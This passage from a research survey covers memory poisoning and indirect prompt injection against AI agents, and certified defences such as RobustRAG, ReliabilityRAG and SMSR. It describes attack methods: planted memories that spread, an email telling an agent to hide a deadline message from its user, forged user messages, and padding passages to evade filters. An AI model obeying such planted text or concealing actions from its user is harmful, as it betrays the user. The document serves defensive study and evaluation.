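The model that decides what to save can matter more than the model that answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 did both jobs in an open-source assistant called Hermes Agent, it stored the planted content 20% of the time and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. When a separate system wrote the memories and Claude only answered, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests used different agents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model may refuse to save a false memory yet still rely on one that is already stored.

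A second paper called *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters checking records one at a time can also admit records that become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together. The voting model can't represent this combined effect because it adds up what each record supports alone.

### When outputs become new records

The poisoning theorems assume that the attacker changes a limited number of items in a fixed dataset before someone asks a question. But an agent that saves its own work changes the dataset every time it acts.

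Suppose five records lie near a common request, and an attacker planted three of them. The agent follows the majority of nearby records and saves the result as another record of the same request. After ten requests, there are 13 poisoned records and two clean ones. If the attacker had planted only two of the original five, there would be 13 clean records and two poisoned ones. The attacker's first few records matter most because each saved result adds to the initial majority.

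The result is less certain if the agent imitates one nearby record at random. The memory then behaves like Pólya's urn, a probability model in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The poisoned share drifts before it settles, although its expected value stays constant. If one of the first five records is poisoned, poisoned records have a 1 in 16 chance of eventually becoming the majority, even if the attacker does nothing more.

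Real agents often save only successful work, which could stop bad records from leading to more bad records if someone checked what counts as success. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may record a harmful action as a success simply because nobody penalised it. The MINJA attack is designed so that each bad record helps produce the next.

MemoryDojo measures how much poison spreads. Yang and colleagues add the attacker's text to one tool result and let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They exclude retrieved memories from what the agent saves after each session, so poison can't spread just because the system copies its own prompt back into the store. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with poison that another model optimised for each memory system. A descendant is an entry the system created or altered after the session in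 which the poison arrived.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Share of those that retrieved a descendant | Later tasks with the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 63% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 37% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 54% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 46% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 52% | 30% |

With unoptimised poison, descendants appeared in 18% to 40% of the retrievals, and the attacker's action was less common in all five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like an established practice, as we would expect if retrieved entries acted like votes. Alternatively, more persuasive poison may be followed more often and therefore leave more descendants. An experiment could separate these explanations by deleting the descendants and leaving the original in place.

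On longer series that mixed several kinds of task, the attack rate fell over time in four of the systems. In Letta it stayed at around 15%, probably because Letta keeps a core memory permanently in the prompt, so text stored there reaches the model even when it isn't near the query.

A certificate that tolerates two poisoned records applies only while the store contains at most two. An attacker who inserts two records may eventually exceed that limit, because the agent can retrieve them and write poisoned descendants back to the store.

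### Repairing a memory

Deleting the planted record does not remove the records derived from it, and an operator may not know which record was planted. Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, instead lowers the influence of any record that looks suspicious. It multiplies each record's similarity to the query by a weight between 0 and 1. Between tasks, it adds a little random noise to every stored embedding, scores how stable each one is, and reduces the weights of records that score well below average. A record with a low enough weight no longer reaches the top k.

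The table gives attack success for agents using GPT-5.4-mini.

| Attack and task | No defence | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU (end to end) | 100% | 2% |
| AgentPoison, question answering (end to end) | 60% | 0% |
| MINJA, eICU | 91% | 2% |
| MINJA, question answering | 91% | 12% |

Accuracy on ordinary requests also rose in all four cases. It is less clear why the method works. The noise has no preferred direction, so how far it turns an embedding depends on the embedding's length and not on where it points. Two of the three parts of the stability score measure only this turning, so they can't detect that a record lies in an unusual region. The paper's tests of the parts are also puzzling. On eICU, each of two parts cut AgentPoison's success to below 4% when used alone, but together they left it at 77%. DREAM also assumes that most records are uncorrupted, which may stop being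 true near a popular request if the agent keeps copying a bad record.

Blocking poison before it enters memory avoids the problem of descendants. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each candidate memory for risk, source and usefulness. Their strictest policy admitted 15% of GhostWriter's content on average with the three stronger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval reduced overall attack success to below 12% with the stronger models and to 20% with Llama, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

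Such checks have fewer signs of an attack to detect when a false memory contains no instruction. The content filter in *Utility Under Attack* rejected none of the 360 false memories, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections. Ranking memories partly by trust in their source worked better, but it raised accuracy only from 30% to about 48%, still below the 85% measured before the attack.

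## Instructions hidden in tool results and web pages

A filter can catch most prompt injections and still miss every false memory, because a false memory contains a claim rather than an instruction to act. The voting model describes how claims compete, so it covers injected instructions only if the language model treats outside text as evidence rather than as commands.

### A claim has rivals, but an order may have none

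Suppose a user asks an agent to check an inbox for urgent messages, one of which concerns a contract deadline. An attacker could send an email that gives a false, later deadline. If two other emails give the real date, they count as votes against the false one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the attacker's email instead tells the agent to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. Honest emails contain nothing about which messages to mark as read, so they don't count as votes against this instruction, however many there are.

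An injected instruction can also succeed without displacing the user's request, because an agent can carry out both, whereas a nearest-neighbour vote has only one winner. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents and found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a prerequisite for its task and did both. Attacks compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. It must therefore have done both in at least 20.6% of attacked runs, which is more than three quarters of the compromised ones.

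### A neighbourhood of one

A defender of the voting model can reply that a single tool result is a neighbourhood of size one. Its margin is 1 and its tolerance is zero, so an attacker who controls the result controls the vote. If the result mixes legitimate text with an injected instruction, the legitimate text contains nothing for or against the attacker's action, and the count is still one to zero. Prompt injection would then be the case k = 1, where the bounds guarantee no protection.

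This defence correctly predicts that every model will be vulnerable. But if a planted instruction wins the vote one to zero, it should nearly always work, and against recent models it usually fails.

### 271,588 attempts against 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of these succeeded (3.2%). The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. In each one, the participant knew the conversation so far and the target action, and could write text in one marked place, such as the body of an email. For an attempt to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply.

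Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts, and they broke Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

The vote count can't explain the differences between models, because within a scenario every model faced one planted text in the same place. The earlier formula for prior knowledge adds a term w·p₀, where p₀ is the probability that a model gives an answer before it reads any outside text. Presumably no model would hide a deadline message unprompted, so p₀ for the harmful action is close to zero in all of them. The differences then have to come from the weight w, which nobody has measured separately. The formula can't predict the 13 success rates, because with a free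 weight for each model it could fit any values.

General ability did not reliably predict how well a model resisted attack. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

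In one case in the memory tests by Torres and colleagues, the system least affected by false evidence followed a standard injection most often. This suggests that w does not measure a general resistance to outside text, which should help a system resist both false facts and orders.

### Attacks that transfer downwards

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true.

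| Model the attack first broke | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | (source model) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Over 10% on every model except Opus | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 25–64% on the more vulnerable models | 0% |

The first row covers only 44 attacks. Its range is high given that attacks often failed when repeated on the same model they had succeeded against. Against Claude and GPT models, these repeated attacks succeeded at least half the time.

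The voting model could explain the asymmetry if each attack had a strength and each model had a threshold. An attack strong enough to pass a high threshold would then pass all the lower ones. The results fit this idea fairly well, but they don't support votes in particular, because the strength here comes from wording and not from the number of planted items or their distance from a query. One threshold per model is also too simple. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but more of the rerun attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Gemini's attack success rate in the competition also varied by task, from 16.2% when it operated a graphical interface to 8.9% when it called tools.

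### Why INFUSE reports a higher rate

Researchers had measured injections for several years before the competition. BIPIA added malicious text directly to prompts, and InjecAgent placed it in a single simulated tool call. AgentDojo, from 2024, gave agents longer tasks with purpose-built tools for email, banking and shopping. These benchmarks showed that the problem was general, but their fixed attacks are a poor measure of how vulnerable models are now that developers have trained them to resist those attacks.

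INFUSE gives agents a real command line and 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 56 attacks by hand and planted them in files, filenames or program output that the agent would encounter. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, a language model judge classified an average of 19.6% of runs as compromised. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, though the lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is unreliable because a spending limit cut its runs short.

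This average is six times the competition's 3.2%, but the two numbers measure different things.

| | Competition | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Participants revised them after seeing replies | 56 fixed texts |
| What counts as a trial | Every attempt, including failed drafts | One run for each pair of task and attack |
| What counts as success | The harmful action, usually with concealment | Any influence on the agent's actions or decisions |
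| Models | Recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | A mixture, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 |

The concealment rule alone makes a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of competition attempts, but its reply met the other conditions in only about half of those.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing agent. They then took 456 pairs of task and attack that had compromised a model there and repeated them with the same model in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since they repeated only pairs that had already succeeded once.

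INFUSE's judge, by contrast, probably undercounts compromised runs. Human reviewers considered 60 runs in a sample compromised, and the judge missed 24 of them, although the sample deliberately included many difficult cases.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The Decoder reported the table's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and for the later models in Gray Swan's 15-attempt test, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6.

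| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
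| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in a separate test of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. If this is the same Gray Swan test, the model's attack success rate is below 2.0%.

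If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, close to the measured 33.6%. At least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. Attacks must therefore fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others, a difference the 4.7% average doesn't reflect.

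According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in tool content, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and, for the other two versions of GPT-5.6, 3.32% (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna).

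### Copies, position, honest text and relevance

An experiment could test the voting model directly by keeping the wording of an injected instruction fixed and varying how many copies the agent reads. Suppose one copy works in 5% of runs. If each copy had its own independent chance, four copies would work in about 19% of runs. If copies counted as votes against a fixed prior, success would stay low until the copies outweighed the prior, and then jump. INFUSE's software can plant an attack in several places at once, but Nguyen and colleagues don't compare success rates across different numbers of copies.

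They don't compare positions either. Of their 56 attacks, 50 come after the honest text, five come before it and one replaces it. Each attack also has its own wording and goal, so five cases are too few to isolate the effect of position.

The evidence on whether honest text dilutes a hidden instruction is indirect. Longer runs normally contain more honest text, so dilution should make them safer, but for any given model, run length had almost no correlation with compromise. Models that took longer on the same tasks when not under attack were compromised more often (a correlation of about 0.50). However, longer runs also give an agent more chances to encounter the instruction, which could cancel any dilution.

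The competition varied relevance little, because the attacker's action was always related to the agent's task. However, 63 versions of one template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to one another, so participants had barely adapted them to the different tasks. This is hard to explain if a text's influence depends mainly on its similarity to the user's request. Fitting in with the task may still help. INFUSE's attack success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Nguyen and colleagues examined five high-scoring tasks and found that the injected text looked like a plausible part of the work, but they did not examine low-scoring tasks for comparison.

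### Ranking instructions by their source

The defences suggested by nearest-neighbour theory, adding honest items or limiting each item's weight, do little against a planted instruction that no honest text contradicts. Developers have instead tried to train models to decide whether to follow an instruction based on its source. Typically, the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and text from tools has no authority. The training examples include tool results with planted instructions, and the model learns to use the information in those results without following the instructions. One such method, StruQ, also puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the prompt.

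Training models to resist injection clearly reduces the success of fixed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta's two Meta-SecAlign models, which were trained this way, with the Llama models they are based on. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model did less well in the competition, where people could adapt their attacks. It was one of the open-weight models, which Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

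Attackers can also forge the source of an instruction. In the competition's reruns, attacks that imitated the formatting of trusted messages, or included fake messages from the user, were among the most successful, with success rates of around 30%. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a file, because a user who asks an agent to install a program probably wants it to follow the steps in the program's documentation.

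A developer can also state the ranking in the prompt, without retraining the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this and other defences on five models, using tasks and attacks chosen because they often succeeded.

| Defence | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the model to obey only the user's task, with reminders | 14.3% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing outside text to remove commands | 41.9% |
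| Blocking text that Qwen Guard flags | 43.8% |
| Blocking text that Llama Guard flags | 44.0% |

Not every defence ran on the same tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But the fall from 58.2% to 14.3% is too large to dismiss, and the planted text, its position and the number of copies all stayed the same.

Under the new prompt, at least two models seem to have kept using outside text as information while obeying it less. The voting model cannot represent that change because it gives each passage a single weight. Its natural explanation is that the prompt lowered the weight of all outside text, but the agents needed that text to do their work, so they should then have completed fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more and GPT-4o-mini 8.6 points more, although Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer.

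Paraphrasing was much less reliable, and it raised attack success slightly for two models. One reason may be that some injections make a false claim about the task, such as that a security audit must happen before any code can change. Removing the commanding tone leaves the claim intact, and an agent that believes it may still act on it. Such attacks fall between the two categories, because the agent is misled about what its user requires.

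### Separating data from control

In a stricter approach, the agent plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks it to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague at the address in a contact file. The agent plans to open the file, extract the address and send the minutes. A second model with no access to tools reads the file and returns only an address. An instruction in the file to forward invoices has no effect, because the second model's output cannot add steps to the plan.

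CaMeL, a 2025 system, runs the plan as a program, has an isolated model read the untrusted text, and uses rules derived from the user's request to control where each piece of data may go. This protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

Nguyen and colleagues built a partial version for Mini-SWE-Agent. It checks each command against rules derived from the user's request, but still lets the model choose its next command after reading untrusted text. Attack success changed by between −3.5 and +4.2 percentage points across five models, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Progent, which permits only the kinds of command a task needs, didn't measurably reduce attack success either. It also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% in three of the four models they measured. Many attacks probably used the same commands as the legitimate work. An agent that has to edit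 configuration files can also edit them for an attacker, and a rule about commands can't distinguish the two.

These results aren't evidence against the full CaMeL design, which would have kept the untrusted text away from the model that chooses the commands. That design is limiting, though, because an agent can't always plan before it reads. For example, an agent asked to fix whatever is causing an error has to choose later steps based on what it finds in the files.

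Separation also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false facts. In the contact-file example, an attacker who can edit the file can't add a step to the plan but can replace the colleague's address, and the agent will send the minutes to the wrong person. If three independent files list the address, a majority vote can still pick the right one when a single entry is false. Once outside text can only supply values, the bounds for neighbour votes apply to any step that chooses a value by majority.

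## Defences that make the system vote, and what they can guarantee

A majority vote over addresses or dates can still be correct despite a few false entries, but a language model that reads every passage in one prompt doesn't work this way. One passage can outweigh the rest, cast doubt on them, or contain an instruction that none of them contradicts. A developer can instead add a vote outside the model by having it read the passages separately and combining the results with a fixed rule that limits how much each passage can change the outcome. The premise of limited influence then holds by design, regardless of how attention works inside the model.

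Reading each passage separately also limits an injected instruction to one vote, the same as a false claim, because the instruction can control only the model's reply from that passage. A passage that calls the other sources outdated can't discredit them, because they aren't in the same prompt.

### RobustRAG step by step

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG, which they present as the first defence against poisoned passages with a certificate for free text. Its main version works as follows:

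1. The retriever returns k passages as usual.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
3. The system drops the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the others, counting each keyword at most once per reply.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
5. The model answers the question from those keywords, without seeing any passage.

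The defence counts keywords because replies rarely match word for word. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings, but both add one to the count for "Everest". A planted passage can add at most one to the count for "Fuji", however often it repeats the word.

The certificate is simplest for multiple-choice questions. An attacker who inserts k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, so the proof uses only the votes from the top k − k′ honest passages. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes, the attacker can't change the result. For example, if one of ten passages is planted, a 5–3 vote among the nine honest passages, with one abstaining, is safe, but a 5–4 vote is not.

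For free text, the proof sorts keywords by their counts among the honest replies. Suppose the threshold is three and the attacker has one passage. Keywords with three or more mentions always survive, and those with fewer than two never do. The attacker decides only whether keywords with exactly two mentions survive. Five such keywords give 32 possible keyword lists. The certification procedure runs the model on every list and takes the quality of the worst answer as the guarantee. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, the procedure certifies nothing.

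This calculation needs the honest passages and the correct answer, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't check a live answer. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG had 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy. Ordinary RAG had 69% accuracy without an attack and no certified accuracy. The main tests assume one malicious passage among ten. Some of RobustRAG's 33-point gap probably comes from questions with few relevant passages, where the lead is too small to certify. Some may also come from answers that no real attack would change, since attack success fell from over 90% to about 10%.

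Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so a second version combines the replies while the model is still writing them. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. This is a kernel average with equal weights and labels between 0 and 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the top two tokens have nearly equal totals, the system can use the model's prediction without any passages, because the attacker can't influence that prediction.

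*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) measures how much performance the keyword version loses by comparing it with ordinary RAG and with the paper's own defence, using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. The table gives results without an attack and with an injected instruction in the top-ranked passage.

| Task | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, accuracy | 77% → 49% | 71% → 68% | 76% → 70% |
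| NQ, accuracy | 67% → 31% | 60% → 58% | 66% → 60% |
| Writing biographies, score out of 100 | 81 → 66 | 61 → 60 | 80 → 78 |

The attack hardly affects RobustRAG, but on biographies RobustRAG scores lower without an attack than ordinary RAG does under attack. A biography needs many facts, and a fact that appears in only one or two passages may not reach the keyword threshold.

### Choosing passages that agree

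ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss by using the separate replies only to choose passages. A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of replies. The system finds the largest set of passages whose replies don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those passages together. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with higher-ranked passages. With 20 passages there are about a million possible sets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

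*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings instead of replies, while *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) chooses passages by their effect on a separate encoder. The four defences have quite different proven guarantees.

| Defence | What it compares or combines | Poisoned share the proof allows | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Keywords or token probabilities from separate replies | Any stated number, if the honest lead is large enough | A minimum quality for the answer |
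| ReliabilityRAG | Contradictions between separate replies | Up to one fifth, with an accurate contradiction detector | A high chance, for large k, that the model reads no poisoned passage |
| PRA-RAG | Embeddings of small sets of passages | Sets without poison must be the majority | A limit on how far the combined embedding moves |
| RAGSentinel | Changes in an encoder's internal state | Under one half, if poisoned passages lie far from the others | The model reads no poisoned passage |

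With a perfect contradiction detector, ReliabilityRAG would remove any poisoned minority, just as a plain majority vote would outvote it. With an imperfect one, the theorem requires the rate of false alarms, meaning reported contradictions between two honest replies, to be below μ/m, where m is the number of honest passages and μ is less than one half. That limit is at most 6.25% for eight honest passages and 1.25% for 40. The theorem also limits the rate at which the detector may miss contradictions between an honest reply and a malicious one to at most about 37%.

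Shen and colleagues use a detector that is about 91% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 70% accurate on deliberately hard ones. These figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether the detector meets the conditions. The theorem also applies only when k is "large enough", and a larger k makes the limit on false alarms stricter.

Researchers disagree about whether these defences should use retrieval rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker can manipulate rank. They seem to be right for a plain embedding store, where a planted passage that copies the question can easily rank first.

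For larger sets of passages, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, answers from each pair, and looks for agreement among the answers. The draw favours higher-ranked passages, and by default each rank gets 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The system still performed reasonably well on NQ when 40% of the passages were poisoned, but the poisoned passages held the lowest ranks. The bottom 20 of 50 passages have only 3.7% of the total weight and would affect about 7% of the pairs. The test therefore doesn't show that the method works when an attacker controls 40% of the vote.

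### Geometric majorities

PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and joins the three embeddings in each set into one long vector. It chooses the set whose vector needs the smallest radius around it to include more than half of all the vectors. It then averages that set's three embeddings, weighted by similarity to the question, and passes the average to the model as context.

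One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 sets clean, a majority, but two leave only 20. The method therefore tolerates one poisoned passage in eight, whereas a unanimous vote among eight single passages would tolerate three. Larger sets reduce the tolerance further. With 12 passages, sets of three tolerate two poisoned passages and sets of five only one.

The certificate limits how far an attacker can rotate the combined embedding. Under PoisonedRAG on NQ, the average limit is 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B. Similarity is zero at 90 degrees, so these limits allow the meaning to change almost completely. The measured results are much better than the guarantee. Attack success on NQ falls from 46% to 1% for Mistral-7B. Tan and colleagues say the method doesn't need clean and poisoned passages to be clearly separate in the embedding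 space, but in an appendix they call this separation necessary for selecting a clean set.

RAGSentinel gives its encoder the question alone and then the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. After subtracting the average change, it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. It scores each passage by its distance from this median and from its nearest neighbours, then keeps at most half of the passages (five out of ten), even when nobody has attacked the store.

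Its theorem guarantees a clean prompt only under strict conditions. Because subtracting the average makes the vectors for all ten passages sum to zero, the conditions require that, if one passage is poisoned, its vector be more than 12 times as far from the centre of the honest vectors as any two honest vectors are from each other. Honest passages often contain different facts about a subject, so few real prompts are likely to meet this condition.

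The filter works well in cases its proof does not cover. With one poisoned passage among ten, Quan and colleagues measured attack success of at most 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks. Success stayed below 14% with two poisoned passages, but with four or more, the models gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by at most 6 for the other two models. RAGSentinel calls the main model only once per question and took about a third as long as RobustRAG.

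After filtering, RAGSentinel and ReliabilityRAG give the model all the remaining passages together, so nothing limits the influence of a poisoned passage that gets through. RobustRAG avoids this weakness.

### The arithmetic of a memory certificate

*SMSR* applies voting to an agent's stored memory. It retrieves m candidate entries and runs the agent several times, each time on k of them chosen at random. A language model judge labels each reply as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns a reply with the most common label.

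Suppose one of 20 candidates is poisoned and each run reads five. A run misses the poisoned entry with probability 15/20 = 0.75. The proof assumes the worst, that every run containing the entry gives a malicious reply. With five runs, the probability that at least three contain it is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The certificate therefore limits attack success to 10.4%. With 11 candidates, the chance of a clean run falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, and the limit rises to 41.5%.

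| Candidates | Poisoned | Chance that a run is clean | Certified limit | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 55% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 40% | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 32% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 20% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate comes from 450 trials on invented questions about company policy. The rates are close to the limits because a poisoned entry nearly always worked once a run had read it. When the attacker paraphrased the entry, the attack succeeded in 43.1% of trials with 11 candidates, slightly above the limit but within sampling error.

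If each of the 20 entries cast one vote, three poisoned entries would lose 17 to 3. They can have much more influence here because each run reads five entries and the proof assumes that one poisoned entry is enough to decide the reply. If each run read only one entry, the limit for three poisoned entries would fall from 68.4% to 2.7%, but most runs would then have too little information to answer.

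The proof also does not fully cover the algorithm. It limits the chance that more than half of the labels are malicious, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. With seven runs, three malicious labels win if two of the others are correct and two are neither correct nor malicious. If the clean runs always split in this way, the limit for one poisoned entry among 20 would be about 24%, not the 7.1% that the paper gives. With five runs, two malicious labels can at best tie for first place, but if ties went to the attacker, the limit would rise from 10.4% to about 37%. The system could fix this by refusing to answer unless more than half of the labels agree.

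### A known limit, a reliable judge and enough true records

*SMSR* argues that RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG don't suit a growing memory because nobody knows in advance how many poisoned entries the agent will retrieve, but its own certificate also needs a limit on that number. To keep attack success below 10%, the system needs about 19 candidates for each poisoned entry. The paper suggests enforcing a limit with write quotas for each user, checks for near-duplicates, and logs that let an operator remove bad entries. An attacker with several accounts could get round a quota, and an agent that writes new records based on poisoned ones can exceed the limit without any further action by the attacker.

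The assumption of a reliable judge is more awkward. If a judge can reliably tell from a question and a reply that the reply is malicious, the system could discard that reply, and there would be little need for a vote. In the tests, two Claude models agreed on 97.6% of 84 labels, so they were consistent with each other, but nobody checked the labels against human judgement. A safer design might use the judge only to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. The system could then count groups of matching replies without having to identify which group is true.

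Comparing the exact text of the replies would avoid the need for a judge, but it would split the vote of the clean runs. If two poisoned runs both return "The expense limit is $50,000" and three clean runs return differently worded versions of "I don't know", the false answer wins with two votes. This happens because there are few ways to state a figure and many ways to express doubt. In one test of 15 scenarios, the attacker succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system compared exact text, and 13.3% of the time when it counted labels on the same replies. The 13.3% was low by chance. Over 30 repetitions the rate with labels rose to 37.8%, which is still far below the rate with exact text.

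All these defences also need enough independent sources for the true answer. Xiang and colleagues say that if the model has no reliable knowledge of its own, robust generation is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person couldn't tell from the passages which answer was right.

Suppose only one of SMSR's 20 candidates contains the true answer and the rest are irrelevant. Each run reads that candidate with probability 0.25, so at least three of five runs read it only 10.4% of the time. The same limit protects the system from a lone false entry. Irrelevant entries dilute true and false ones equally, so the certificate can improve while the agent becomes less able to answer. In the paper's own tests this loss was small, with the share of ordinary questions answered correctly falling from 90% to 85%.

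### Can a content filter replace the vote?

A filter that recognised poisoned text would need less compute than running a model repeatedly. However, *SMSR* offers a theorem that no deterministic filter can provide a useful certificate if it decides whether to admit an entry from the entry's content and the query. The theorem assumes that fluent text exists close to any query in the embedding space, and concludes that some malicious entry always gets through.

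The proof adds a false claim to an on-topic text long enough that the embedding hardly changes, so the entry passes any similarity threshold. This argument works for filters that use such thresholds, but the theorem is stated for every deterministic filter. Two counterexamples are a filter that rejects everything and one that admits only entries from a fixed list of approved texts.

It is easy to defend the weaker claim that no filter can admit every true record and reject every false one when the text and the question don't reveal which are true. Suppose one company has an expense limit of $5,000 and another has a limit of $50,000. A filter that sees only the question and the sentence "The limit is $50,000" must make the same decision for both. If it admits the sentence, it lets a false record into the first company's memory, and if it rejects the sentence, it removes a true record from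 the second's.

Even this version doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a system must verify who wrote each entry. RobustRAG has a certificate without this check, because it limits the number of poisoned passages instead of trying to identify them. SMSR's random sampling could do the same.

Filters can stop known attacks. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that PoisonedRAG texts contain unusually many words from the question and the attacker's answer, and introduces a filter, FilterRAG, to detect them. A small language model answers the question from each passage, and FilterRAG removes the passage if its density of words related to the question and that answer exceeds a threshold. On NQ with GPT-3.5, FilterRAG cut attack success from 88% to 3% and raised accuracy from 11% to 76%, compared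 with 83% on a clean store.

The test favoured the filter, since each question came with two planted passages and two clean ones, and the system needed to keep two. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, and the result depends on a good threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increased attack success from 9% to 54%, and lowering it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62%. An attacker who knows about the filter could pad a planted passage with unrelated words to make it look less dense.

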